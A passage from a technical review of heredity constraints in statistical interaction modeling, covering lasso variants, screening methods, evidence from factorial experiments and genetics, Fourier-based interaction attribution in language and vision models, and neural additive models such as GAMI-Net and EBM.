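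The hierarchical lasso can use the lower setting with less harm, because most products then face higher thresholds. Of the 45 products with two real parents, noise lifts fewer than one above 2.5 on average. Some real interactions also fall below the higher thresholds, but in this design the extra main effects improved the predictions more than the lost interactions worsened them.

When only interactions existed, the all-pairs lasso found more of them and predicted better than the hierarchical lasso. The hierarchical lasso's lower thresholds for main effects admitted only noise, and its higher thresholds for interactions removed part of the signal.

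Bien and colleagues also simulated data with more features than observations, in which the true interactions obeyed the hierarchy. The hierarchical lasso again predicted best. The lasso without interactions predicted better than the all-pairs lasso, which did not detect interactions accurately enough to make up for the main effects it missed.

### Fitting effects together or in sequence

Stepwise selection with heredity beat the methods without heredity when the truth was hierarchical. In the other three cases, it behaved much like a model with no interactions. This helped when the truth had no interactions, but when the truth was anti-hierarchical or had only interactions, stepwise selection did much worse than the hierarchical lasso at both prediction and finding real interactions.

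Forward selection can add an interaction only after the main effects of both its features are in the model. Suppose that only interactions are real and that forward selection has added five main effects, all of them noise. Those five features form 10 of the 435 pairs, so any particular real interaction has about a 2% chance of being eligible. The anti-hierarchical case is hardly better, because the main effects that enter first belong to features with no real interactions. The hierarchical lasso avoids this problem because a strong enough interaction can bring its main effects into the model with it.

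*Reluctant Interaction Modeling* (Yu, Bien and Tibshirani, 2019) notes that main effects and products are uncorrelated when the features follow a normal distribution centered on zero. A main-effects fit to such data doesn't indicate which pairs matter, so a rule that admits only pairs of selected features excludes real interactions between features with no main effects almost at random.

Fitting main effects first does not have this drawback if every pair stays eligible. Sprinter, the method in *Reluctant Interaction Modeling*, fits the main effects, computes each product once to check whether it explains the residuals, and then runs a lasso on the main effects and the chosen products. It favors a main effect over an interaction that explains the data equally well, which keeps some of the preference for main effects that helped the hierarchical lasso. But it never requires an interaction's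 parents to be in the model, so pure interactions remain eligible.

### Testing each pair against its own parents

*Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, which Aymen Echarghaoui and Robert Tibshirani revised in September 2026, tests each pair of features separately by regressing the outcome on the two features and their product, then recording the p-value of the product's coefficient. Because the regression includes both parents, this coefficient reflects only what they leave unexplained. A pure interaction such as the hallway light would pass this test easily.

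The procedure then sorts the p-values and cuts the list at a large gap. The simpler rule uses the widest gap on a logarithmic scale, so it keeps at least one pair even if all of them are noise. A second rule, the normalized gap, multiplies each gap by its position in the list, because chance alone produces wider gaps among the smallest p-values. It keeps nothing unless the largest result passes a threshold, about 9.0 for 435 pairs. If the fourth and fifth p-values are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, the gap between them is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Four times that is 18.4, so the rule keeps the first four pairs, provided no other gap scores higher. When all pairs are noise and their p-values are independent, the rule keeps any pairs 5% of the time.

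The surviving pairs go into a final regression. uniPairs fits them jointly with the main effects, while uniPairs-2stage fits the main effects first and then uses the pairs to explain what the main effects do not. Only uniPairs-2stage has a heredity setting, which can be strong, weak or none (the default). The setting has no effect if the first stage selects no main effects. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani suggest uniPairs-2stage when an analyst expects main effects and heredity, and uniPairs when heredity may not hold.

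They compared these procedures with sprinter and glinternet on 18,000 simulated data sets, with 80 to 400 features and 100 to 1,000 observations. The hierarchical lasso was too slow to include. The true models were similar to those of Bien and colleagues, with an added mixed model in which some interactions had parents and others did not. No model had more than six main effects and six interactions. The table gives averages over all the data sets.

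| Method | Terms in the model | Interactions selected | False share of selected interactions | Real interactions found | Test R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glinternet | 6,227 | 6,158 | 71% | 49% | 0.35 |
| sprinter | 28 | 20 | 91% | 6% | 0.34 |
| uniPairs, widest gap | 10 | 4.0 | 60% | 20% | 0.30 |
| uniPairs, normalized gap | 12 | 5.4 | 20% | 19% | 0.30 |
| uniPairs-2stage, widest gap | 11 | 3.9 | 59% | 20% | 0.33 |
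| uniPairs-2stage, normalized gap | 11 | 4.1 | 19% | 19% | 0.30 |

R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. Glinternet had the highest R², and the other methods' squared errors were about 2% to 9% larger.

Glinternet enforces strong heredity, yet it selected by far the most false interactions. With 300 observations and 400 features, it selected thousands of interactions whichever model was true, even one with only main effects. At most six interactions were real, so nearly all the interactions in a model with thousands are false. The average false share is only 71%, so glinternet must have selected few interactions or none in many of the data sets. It also often selected more than 100 main effects when six were real.

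Glinternet's design helps explain this result. Unlike the hierarchical lasso, it does not require a stronger signal to select an interaction whose parents have no effect, so it can satisfy strong heredity by adding false parents along with a false interaction. Only the hierarchical lasso's design gives a reason to expect fewer chance interactions.

Sprinter's share of false pairs is high because, to save computation, it passes a fixed number of pairs to its final lasso. That number is roughly the number of observations divided by its logarithm. For 300 observations, it is about 53 pairs, of which at most six are real.

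The normalized gap reduced the false share of selected interactions by about two thirds and lost almost no real ones. The 20% figure still needs care, because a data set with no selected interactions presumably counts as having no false ones. If only 40% of the data sets had any selected interactions, for instance, an overall average of 20% would mean that the false share in those data sets averaged 50%. The comparison also did not vary the heredity setting, so the lower false share reflects the test and the cutoff, not the heredity rule.

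Echarghaoui and Tibshirani prove that uniPairs excludes all false terms with high probability if its screen keeps every real interaction. That condition usually failed in the simulations, where the screen lost most of the real interactions. The proof also assumes that irrelevant terms have little correlation with the outcome, which rules out substitute interactions. Correlated features also cause problems for the screen. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5 and only one interaction is real, a pair that shares one feature with that interaction appears to have an interaction 60% as large.

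### Resistance to HIV drugs

Mutations in HIV can make it resistant to drugs, and both groups of statisticians predicted this resistance from the sites of the mutations. Bien and colleagues studied six drugs, with 211 to 218 mutation sites and 784 to 1,073 samples for each. They trained on half of the samples, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. For five of the drugs, the weak hierarchical lasso had a lower test error than the all-pairs lasso for most numbers of measured sites. However, when each method used its best setting, no method had the lowest error for every drug, and in several cases a model with only main effects appeared best.

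*Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* analyzes one of these drugs, using 1,005 samples and the 69 mutations that occurred in at least 5% of them. Both new procedures selected 24 main effects and the same four of the 2,346 possible pairs. Over 50 random splits, their test errors were slightly higher than glinternet's, but they selected far fewer interactions and their selections varied less across splits.

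The four pairs also showed unusually large interactions when Echarghaoui and Tibshirani examined each pair separately, while glinternet's pairs were about average. This is weak evidence that the four interactions are real, because the new procedures choose pairs by that same measure. Nobody knows the true interactions in these data, so the share of false pairs is unknown for every method.

### Screening features by the trace an interaction leaves

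Testing every pair of features is slow when there are thousands of them. In *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions*, Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025) avoid this by screening single features first. Their model, SDAMI, has no explicit heredity rule, and they say it can find pure interactions that heredity-based methods miss.

SDAMI works in three stages. The first fits a smooth curve for each feature and keeps only the features whose curves are not flat. The second forms pairs from the remaining features and uses a group lasso to select main effects and pairs. The third fits small neural networks to the selected effects. With 150 features there are 11,175 possible pairs, but if only six features pass the first stage, 15 pairs remain.

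The first stage relies on what Hung and colleagues call an effect footprint. For a part $f$ of the true model that depends on several features jointly, the footprint of feature $j$ is

$$m_j(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_j = x]$$

This is the average value of $f$ over all cases in which feature $j$ equals $x$. If $f = x_1x_2$ and the two features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average of $f$ is 0 when $x_1 = 0$ and 0.5 when $x_1 = 1$. The average therefore depends on $x_1$ even though the formula has no separate term for $x_1$.

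Their theorem gives the exact condition for a footprint to be flat. When the features are independent, any such function splits uniquely into a constant, a part for each single feature, a part for each pair, and so on, with each part after the constant averaging to zero over any one of its features. Fixing the value of feature $j$ and averaging over the rest removes every part that involves another feature, leaving only the constant and the single-feature part for $j$. The footprint is therefore flat exactly when that single-feature part is zero.

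The single-feature part of a joint function is that feature's main effect, so the first stage of SDAMI searches for main effects, including those contained in joint functions. The second stage pairs only the features that pass the first, so an interaction is eligible only if both of its features have a detectable main effect. This is strong heredity applied at the screening stage, but SDAMI's final model can contain the joint function without separate terms for its two features.

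SDAMI misses exclusive-or on balanced data. Neither switch of the hallway light has a main effect, so both footprints are flat. The first stage therefore has no basis for keeping either switch, and SDAMI then never considers the pair. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this case, along with products of independent features that average to zero, and list symmetric binary features among the limitations of their method.

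They argue that such cases are rare because real features are usually correlated, seldom perfectly symmetric, and noisy. Imperfect symmetry does give each feature a marginal effect, but that effect can be too weak to use. Suppose each switch is up 55% of the time. The light then has a correlation of about 0.1 with each switch, which takes about 900 observations to reach three standard errors, even though the product of the switches still predicts the light perfectly. Noise in the outcome doesn't help either, because it leaves the true marginal effects unchanged and gives irrelevant features apparent effects by chance.

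### The interaction-only test of SDAMI

Hung and colleagues tested SDAMI on six simulated cases with 150 features and 150, 300 or 450 observations. The case meant to contain only interactions adds two terms of the form

$$\exp(\sin x + \cos z - 1)$$

where $x$ and $z$ are independent and uniform between −2.5 and 2.5. This expression is the product of a function of $x$ and a function of $z$, and both functions are always positive. Averaging over $z$ leaves a curve in $x$, and averaging over $x$ leaves a curve in $z$. Over the stated range, these main effects account for about 85% of the variance of each term and the interaction for only 15%. The case therefore does not test whether SDAMI can find pure interactions. None of the other five cases does so either.

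The prediction errors fit this reading. With 150 observations, SDAMI had an error of 0.46, NODE-GAM, a model with no interactions, had 0.52, and GAMI-Net, a neural network that enforces heredity, had 5.85. The GAMI-Net figure may be a reporting mistake, because it is more than five times the error of an ordinary neural network and almost the same as GAMI-Net's error in the case with only main effects, with an identical standard deviation. With 300 observations, GAMI-Net had an error of 0.29 against SDAMI's 0.35, and with 450 both had 0.16, so heredity did not prevent GAMI-Net from predicting well in this case.

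SDAMI selected few false effects. In the interaction-only case with 150 observations, it found 60% of the real effects and had a false-positive rate of about 0.0001, which would amount to about one false pair per data set over 11,175 pairs. In a separate count of pairs alone, SDAMI found 83% to 98% of the real ones, depending on the case, and selected virtually no false ones. When the noise variance depended on one of the features, SDAMI found only 45% of the real effects in the interaction-only case, but it still selected virtually no false ones.

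Hung and colleagues also ran SDAMI without its first stage, which made all 11,175 pairs eligible. In the interaction-only case, the share of real effects found fell from 100% to 33%, and the running time rose from 14 seconds to about 20 minutes. False-positive rates rounded to zero either way. Like the anti-hierarchical result of Bien and colleagues, this shows that restricting the pairs can help a method find more real effects. Here it helped because every interacting feature had a main effect to detect.

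### Chance interactions and changing populations

These simulations support heredity as a guard against chance interactions, provided that an interaction without real parent effects needs extra evidence to be selected and that main effects carry much of the signal. Most of the simulations met the second condition because the researchers designed them that way. When Bien and colleagues removed the main effects, the constraint made the results worse. How much it helps on real data therefore depends on how often real interactions come with parent effects, which a simulation cannot determine.

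The simulations provide no evidence about unstable combinations, because the same rule generates the outcome in the training and test data. An interaction counts as false only if its true coefficient is zero. To imitate the winter outbreak, a researcher could give the product of fever and town a coefficient of 3 in the training data and 0 in the test data. The scoring used in these studies would credit a method that selected the product from the training data with finding a real interaction, and would penalize a method that left it out.

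## How often interactions come with their parent effects in experiments and in language models

In *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) measured how often real interactions have parent effects. They collected 46 published experiments, with 113 measured responses, in which engineers set each factor to a low or high value. They counted an effect as active if it stood out from the noise, and 41% of main effects did. An interaction between two factors was active in 33% of cases when both of its parent effects were active, 4.5% when one was, and 0.48% when neither was.

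An analyst could use these three numbers directly in Chipman's prior. To work out how many real interactions a strict heredity rule would exclude, the analyst also needs to know how common each kind of pair is. The calculation below assumes that the parents are active independently of each other.

| Active parents | Share of all pairs | Chance that the interaction is active | Share of active interactions |
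|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.41² = 17% | 33% | 70% |
| One | 2 × 0.41 × 0.59 = 48% | 4.5% | 28% |
| None | 0.59² = 35% | 0.48% | 2% |

A procedure that considers only pairs with two active parents would therefore miss nearly a third of the active interactions, while one that requires only one active parent would miss about 2%.

The independence assumption implies that 7.9% of all pairs have an active interaction, but the paper gives this share as 11% in one place and 7.4% in another. The lower figure fits the assumption fairly well. To get 11% from the same three probabilities, about 30% of pairs would need two active parents instead of 17%, which could happen if active main effects cluster in certain experiments. Almost 90% of active interactions would then have two active parents, so strong heredity would miss only about a tenth of them.

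Averages also hide experiments in which the rule does badly. One of the 46 experiments studied a wet clutch, which transmits torque between plates running in oil. Five of the nine active interactions involved plate grooving, although grooving had no active main effect. An engineer who dropped grooving after looking at main effects would have lost more than half of the active interactions. Weak heredity would keep any of the five whose other factor had an active main effect.

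### What the rates imply for chance interactions

Suppose again that ten of thirty features have main effects and that the test for interactions has a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose also that interactions occur at the rates Li and colleagues found and that the test detects every real one.

| Active parents | Pairs | Real interactions | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 15 | 1.5 |
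| One | 200 | 9 | 9.6 |
| None | 190 | 0.9 | 9.5 |

With no heredity rule, about 45% of the selected interactions are false. Weak heredity lowers this to about 32% and loses one real interaction out of 25. Strong heredity lowers it to about 9% but loses ten out of 25, or 40%. This loss is larger than the 30% calculated above because only a third of the features have main effects here, so fewer pairs have two parents.

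Weak heredity therefore loses little in this example, since false positives outnumber real interactions ten to one among the pairs it excludes. Among pairs with one parent, false positives and real interactions are about equally common. Stronger evidence would help separate them, which favors raising the threshold for these pairs over excluding them.

The rates may not carry over to the data sets used in machine learning. Li and colleagues studied published engineering experiments in which experts had chosen the factors, presumably expecting them to matter. A table of customer or patient records contains many columns that nobody chose for that reason. The engineers also varied each factor over a narrow range, where most smooth functions are nearly straight and interactions tend to be small.

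### Experiments that can detect curves

A two-level experiment cannot detect a curved effect, because any two points lie on a straight line. Response surface experiments use more levels and can estimate a squared term for each factor. Weese, Ockuly and colleagues sampled 134 papers with 263 responses for *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, from a search covering 1990 to 2014. They counted an effect as active if its p-value was below 0.05, and repeated the analysis with p-values adjusted for the number of tests. Depending on the criterion, 65% to 69% of active interactions had two active parents, 25% to 30% had one, and 5% to 6% had none. The standard errors were about six percentage points for the first two groups and three for the last.

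This agrees well with the 70%, 28% and 2% derived from the two-level experiments. But Weese and colleagues counted only linear effects as parents, whereas a main effect here includes any curve. In one of their examples, an experiment measured the activity of the enzyme lipase at different salt concentrations. The linear effect of sodium chloride was almost exactly zero (p = 0.87), while its squared term had a p-value of 0.004. Activity peaked near the middle of the tested range, so a straight line through the data was nearly flat.

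Weese and colleagues also list which squared terms accompany each interaction, so the shares can be recalculated with either a linear or a squared term counting as a parent effect:

| What counts as a parent effect | Both parents | One parent | No parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term only | 65–69% | 25–30% | 5–6% |
| Linear or squared term | 82–88% | 10–15% | 1–3% |

Strong heredity excludes 12% to 18% of active interactions when nonlinear terms count as parent effects, about half as many as when only linear terms count. A model that fits a curve for each feature should therefore lose fewer real interactions to the rule than a linear model.

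Some of the interactions without active parents are probably errors. By the unadjusted criterion, 58% of linear effects and 21% of interactions were active. Assuming that parents are active independently of each other, interactions were active in about 41% of pairs with two active parents, 13% of pairs with one, and 6% of pairs with none. Noise alone produces p-values below 0.05 in 5% of cases, which would account for nearly all of the active interactions in pairs with no active parents. The median experiment had only 20 runs, so some real parent effects must also have gone undetected, making their interactions look like exceptions to heredity.

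Earlier screening also biases the results in favor of heredity. In 48 of the 134 papers, the researchers mentioned an earlier screening experiment. Such experiments are used to discard factors that seem to have no effect, so an interaction involving a discarded factor could not appear in the later experiment. Weese and colleagues also warn that researchers may not publish experiments with disappointing results, and their sample includes only papers that printed the complete data.

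### Genetic evidence

Geneticists have looked harder for interactions without main effects because they can scan a whole genome instead of a few chosen factors. They call a position in the genome a locus, its main effect an additive effect, and an interaction between loci epistasis. The program *GAMETES* generates artificial genetic data with pure interactions, which a search cannot find by following main effects.

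Some genetic studies seem to be strong evidence against heredity constraints. *The genetic architecture of susceptibility to parasites* reviews research on resistance in animals and plants. Studies that searched only among loci with known main effects found an average of 0.7 interactions each, while those that scanned the whole genome found 1.9. In the whole-genome scans, 123 of the 170 interacting loci (72%) had no identified main effect. *Genetic Insight into Yield-Associated Traits of Wheat Grown in Multiple Rain-Fed Environments* reports that between 52% and 100% of interacting loci had no significant main effect, depending on the trait.

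However, a locus without a detected main effect may still have one. Genome scans test so many loci that they need strict thresholds, and small samples miss many real effects. The scans also test a very large number of pairs, most of which contain no locus with a detectable main effect, so most false interactions will come from such pairs. Missed main effects and false interactions both make interactions appear to follow heredity less often than they do.

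*Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* reports a search over all pairs of loci in yeast that found 387 interactions. Of these, 111, or 29%, did not turn up in a search restricted to loci with main effects. According to the paper, many of the 111 may be false positives of the full search or interactions that the restricted search missed. Only three pairs were left after excluding those in which either locus showed any sign of a main effect or was at a location where an undetected effect was plausible. All three followed the exclusive-or pattern of the hallway light, with one level of gene expression in yeast that had both variants from the same parent strain and another in yeast that had one variant from each. The strict criteria may have removed some real cases, but pure interactions seem to be rare in these data.

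Interactions with only one parent effect seem less rare. *Interaction models matter* discusses the common shortcut of searching for interactions only among loci with main effects. In its rat data, some loci with main effects interact with loci that have none, which weak heredity allows but strong heredity rules out.

Larger yeast studies suggest that interactions are common but small, so the count of exceptions depends heavily on sample size. In *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues (2015) estimated that pairwise interactions explain 9% of the variance of an average trait, compared with 43% for main effects. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, published in August 2026, looked for the strongest interaction between each pair of chromosomes under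 ten growth conditions. Of these 1,200 interactions, 687 were significant, and they explained a median of 1.5% of the variance. The study could only detect effects of about 1.4% or more, so it probably missed many weaker interactions. When effects are this close to the detection limit, an interaction can easily be significant while one of its parent effects is not.

### Interactions within a single text or image

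An experimenter can also vary the input to a trained model to see which parts matter jointly. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) masked some of the words in a text or patches of an image, replacing them with a neutral placeholder. Each word or patch is a feature with two levels, present or masked. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ possible masked versions, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in the set $S$ are present.

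The Fourier expansion splits $f$ into one coefficient for every set of words $T$:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S)$$

Apart from a sign convention, these are the coefficients of a model with −1/+1 coding that includes interactions of any order, so a single word's coefficient is again half its main effect.

Suppose a sentiment model scores "not bad" as +1, "bad" alone as −1, and both "not" alone and an empty text as 0. Keeping "not" leaves the score unchanged when "bad" is masked and raises it by 2 when "bad" is present, so "not" has a main effect of 1. Keeping "bad" lowers the score by 1 when "not" is masked and raises it by 1 when "not" is present, so "bad" has a main effect of 0. The coefficients are 0.5 in size for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.5 for the pair. The interaction therefore satisfies weak heredity but not strong heredity.

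To measure how often a model's interactions come with lower-order terms, Butler and colleagues define the direct subset rate. Let $L$ be the list of the $k$ sets with the largest coefficients. For each set $T$ on the list, one removes each feature in turn and counts how often the remaining set is also on the list. If $h(T)$ is that count and $|T|$ is the number of features in $T$, the rate is the average of the shares $h(T)/|T|$:

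$$\text{direct subset rate} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{T\in L}\frac{h(T)}{|T|}$$

A pair scores 1 if both its features are on the list by themselves, 0.5 if one is, and 0 if neither is.

Butler and colleagues measured this rate on 20 samples from two tasks, classifying movie reviews as positive or negative and matching images with captions. They estimated the coefficients with an earlier method, SPEX, until the estimates explained more than 90% of the variation in the model's output. SPEX assumes that few interactions matter and that each involves few features, but does not assume heredity, so the measurement is not circular. The direct subset rate was consistently above 80%.

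Both models are small by current standards. DistilBERT, which classified the reviews, has about 66 million parameters, and CLIP-ViT-B/32, which matched the images and captions, has about 150 million. Butler and colleagues also used Llama models with billions of parameters to test their search method, but they did not measure the direct subset rate on them.

### How much a high rate proves

The empty set and single features can easily inflate the direct subset rate. In an example from the paper, the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, feature 1, feature 2, and the pair of features 1 and 3. The empty set scores 1 by convention, and each single feature scores 1 because removing it leaves the empty set, which is on the list. The pair scores 0.5 because feature 3 is missing. The rate is therefore 87.5%, even though the only interaction violates strong heredity. A list with the empty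 set, eight single features and one pure interaction would score 90%.

A pair's parents can also be on the list by chance. Suppose an image and its caption have 70 features in total, and the list contains the empty set, 50 single features and 49 pairs drawn at random. Each parent of a random pair has a 50 in 70 chance of being on the list, so the direct subset rate is about 86% even though interactions and main effects are unrelated.

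An appendix to the paper reports two other measures. The staircase rate is the share of sets that can be built up one feature at a time, starting from the empty set, with every intermediate set on the list. For pairs, this is weak heredity. The strong hierarchy rate is the share of sets whose subsets are all on the list. The staircase rate was nearly 100% on both tasks, while the strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as the list grew longer. In the example with random pairs, the two rates would be about 96% and 76%, respectively.

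The results for the movie reviews are harder to explain by chance. Each review had 256 to 512 words, so a list of a given length can include a much smaller share of them. With 400 words and the same mix of 50 single words and 49 random pairs, the direct subset rate would be about 57% and the staircase rate about 62%, well below the measured values. But the comparison depends on the mix, because high rates are weak evidence about interactions if nearly all the largest coefficients belong to single words. Reporting the rates for interactions alone, next to the rates for random pairs, would show whether interactions come with their parent effects more often than chance predicts.

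A model can get a perfect score without relying mainly on separate features. Suppose its output is 1 if two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. This is the product of two 0/1 features that SDAMI's first stage can detect, so each word has a main effect even though neither does anything alone. The Fourier coefficients of the empty set, each word and the pair all have size 1/4, so a model that responds to a spurious phrase in this way would satisfy strong heredity. High rates suggest that models combine words in ways closer to "both present" than to exclusive-or, whether or not the combination is spurious.

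Butler and colleagues also measured interactions separately for each input, whereas a heredity constraint applies to coefficients shared by the whole data set. For example, "not" raises the sentiment score in "not bad" and lowers it in "not good", so it has a main effect in each text. Across a collection in which both phrases are equally common, these effects cancel out, and negation interacts with the tone of the next word without having a main effect. The measured rates therefore cannot be used to work out how many useful interactions a heredity constraint would exclude.

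### Heredity as a search aid

Butler and colleagues wanted to use heredity to find interactions more cheaply. For a text of 100 words, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five words. ProxySPEX gets similar accuracy with about a tenth as many runs, in four steps:

1. It masks random sets of words and records the model's output for each masked text.
2. It trains boosted decision trees to predict the output from which words are present.
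3. It calculates the exact Fourier coefficients of the trees and keeps the largest, of which about 200 are usually enough.
4. If this improves predictions on held-out masks, it re-estimates the coefficients by regression.

The second step favors interactions that satisfy heredity. A tree splits on one word at a time, so it finds an interaction easily when one of the words already improves the prediction by itself. The trees learn staircase functions such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ well, because splitting on one feature makes the effect of the next easier to find. Across four data sets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs of masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso with only single-feature terms.

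The same preference can make the search miss interactions. Butler and colleagues tested this with two artificial functions, each built from ten random sets of five features. One function included terms for all the subsets of these sets, around 300 terms, and boosted trees learned it much better than the lasso, random forests or neural networks did. The other function had only the ten five-way terms, each a parity (exclusive-or extended to more than two features). The trees did poorly on this simpler function because no smaller set of features helped predict its output.

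An auditor who uses ProxySPEX to look for unwanted combinations could therefore miss one that resembles a parity. Checking how well the trees predict the model's output would reveal the omission if the combination often affected the output, but probably not if it contributed little to the total variation. The interactions that ProxySPEX finds are also poor evidence that models obey heredity, because it finds interactions with parents more easily.

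Later work has made the search more accurate without directly testing the assumption on larger models. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees but calculates interactions from them much faster. In tests on 54 data sets, including tasks with language and vision models, ProxySHAP estimated interactions with lower error than ProxySPEX. The tests did not measure how often these interactions came with lower-order terms.

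Thies and colleagues also tried a linear regression with products of features, which has no preference for interactions whose parent effects are present. It was competitive with boosted trees and sometimes better, although it becomes impractical with many features. So the success of boosted trees does not by itself show that the interactions in these models are hierarchical.

Thies and colleagues also point out that the trees give an interaction of exactly zero to any features that never appear together on a path from root to leaf. This can easily happen to two words that form a pure interaction. ProxySHAP can correct for it by estimating interactions in the part of the output that the trees fail to predict. But this correction is noisy, and for interactions of up to $k$ out of $n$ features, it needs many more than $n^{k-1}$ model runs. For combinations of three words in a 300-word text,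 that means far more than 90,000 runs. The correction is therefore least practical for long inputs, where an exhaustive search is also infeasible.

Other researchers use boosted trees in *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) to estimate how much different contributors of training data matter to a text-to-image model. They describe the method of Butler and colleagues as exploiting a hierarchical prior. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) credits ProxySPEX with the tenfold saving but finds that people still struggle to interpret complex interactions between words.

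Interaction searches can nevertheless find causes of errors that single-word explanations miss. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) changed the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, to make the right answer obvious. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, answered correctly only 8% of the time. A standard method that scores words individually attributed the errors to "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found a strong interaction among four words, namely the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the errors almost disappeared.

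The model had apparently learned to associate this combination with the original dilemma, where the answer is not obvious. The combination was spurious for the modified question, but at least two of its words also had individual effects, so weak heredity would not have ruled out their interaction.

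## Neural additive models built with heredity and their test accuracy

Butler and colleagues searched for interactions in models that can combine any number of features. A neural additive model with pairwise terms combines at most two at a time, and it keeps each effect separate from the others:

$$f(x) = \mu + \sum_j h_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, each $h_j$ is a curve that depends on one feature, and each $f_{jk}$ is a surface that depends on two. A separate small neural network produces each curve and surface. The linear pairwise model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and every surface is a multiple of $x_jx_k$.

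Because the prediction is a sum of curves and surfaces, plotting them shows the entire model. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, give an example from hourly bike rentals. One surface, which combines the hour with whether it is a working day, has peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days and steady afternoon demand on other days. Together with a curve for temperature, it explains 84% of the variance.

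### How GAMI-Net chooses interactions

Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, built a model of this form with weak heredity. It trains in three stages:

1. Train the curves for all features together, without interactions. Then add them to an empty model one at a time, largest first, and check the error on separate validation data. Keep the shortest list whose error is within 1% of the lowest.
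2. Take every pair with at least one surviving main effect, and score it by how well a simple tree-like model of the two features predicts the residuals. Train surfaces for the best 20 pairs while the curves stay fixed, then prune the surfaces in the same way.
3. Retrain all surviving curves and surfaces together.

GAMI-Net keeps five main effects if the validation error is 10.00 with eight (the lowest), 10.08 with five and 10.15 with four. It would miss the hallway light at this point, as does the stricter screen of Hung and colleagues.

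Yang and colleagues wanted heredity because it leaves fewer pairs to test and makes the model easier to interpret, and because Li and colleagues had found support for it in factorial experiments. Having fewer pairs still matters because, as Kishimoto (2026) notes in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, the computation needed to train a network for every pair grows with the square of the number of features.

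### Marginal clarity

Heredity depends on how a model divides its output between curves and surfaces, and many divisions give the same predictions. Suppose two independent features are −1 or +1 equally often, and the outcome is the pure interaction $x_1x_2$. A model could represent it as

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad f_{12} = x_1x_2 - x_1$$

The predictions are exactly right and the model satisfies weak heredity, although $x_1$ has no main effect. A model can also violate heredity when $x_1$ has a large main effect. If the outcome is $3x_1 + x_1x_2$, for example, the model could put all of it into the surface and leave $h_1$ at zero.

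GAMI-Net discourages such overlap with a marginal-clarity penalty, which it adds to the training error for each surviving curve and each surface that shares its feature:

$$\Omega(h_j, f_{jk}) = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h_j(x_{ij})\, f_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})\right|$$

In the first example, the average of $x_1(x_1x_2 - x_1)$ is −1, so the penalty is 1. It falls to zero only when the unnecessary curve disappears.

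The separation is incomplete, because the penalty compares a surface with one fitted curve instead of every possible curve. If $h_1$ is a straight line and $x_1$ is symmetric around zero, the surface can contain a term in $x_1^2$ without being penalized. If GAMI-Net has pruned the main effect of $x_2$, the surface can contain that effect too. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, use a more thorough method in their model, GAMI-Lin-T. After training, they fit a sum of two curves to each surface, subtract it from the surface and add it to the main effects.

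Predictive accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model separates these effects. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on records of 45,211 bank clients, predicting who would open a term deposit. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random client who opened a deposit above a random client who did not. Raising the strength from 0.0001 to 0.1 cut the total overlap between curves and surfaces from 1.51 to 0.03, while the AUC went from 93.34% to 93.33%. Only stronger penalties reduced the AUC noticeably, to 91.85% at a strength of 1.

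### Models with no heredity rule or a looser one

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) has the same additive form but builds its curves and surfaces from small decision trees. It fits all the main effects and then scores every pair on the residuals. To score a pair, it divides the plane of the two features into four quadrants and fits a constant in each. Four constants can fit the hallway light exactly, so EBM can find that pure interaction. GAMI-Net uses the same scoring method but only on eligible pairs.

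EBM has no heredity rule, yet every EBM model satisfies strong heredity because EBM never removes a main effect. A heredity rule can exclude an interaction only if the method also discards main effects.

Enouen and Liu's sparse interaction additive networks extend the additive form to interactions among three or more features and relax heredity. Enouen and Liu first train an ordinary neural network and measure how strongly its output depends on each set of features jointly. A larger set becomes a candidate only if at least a share $\tau$ of its subsets has passed a strength threshold. They set $\tau$ to 0.5 in all their experiments. At this setting, if only subsets with one feature fewer count, a triple needs at least two of its three pairs to pass.

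This rule is looser than it looks because of how they measure strength. For independent features that are −1 or +1 equally often, Enouen and Liu prove that the strength of a set $A$ is

$$\sum_{T \supseteq A} c_T^2$$

where $c_T$ is the Fourier coefficient of the set $T$. The strength of a single feature therefore includes every interaction it takes part in. Each switch of the hallway light has a strength of 1, the same as the pair, so the method can find this interaction.

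The formula also implies that a set is never stronger than any of its subsets, so whenever an interaction passes the threshold, all its subsets pass too. With exact measurements, this form of heredity therefore saves computing time but excludes nothing that the threshold alone would keep. If the first network has learned a chance interaction, that interaction makes its features look strong enough to qualify.

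### Comparisons between whole methods

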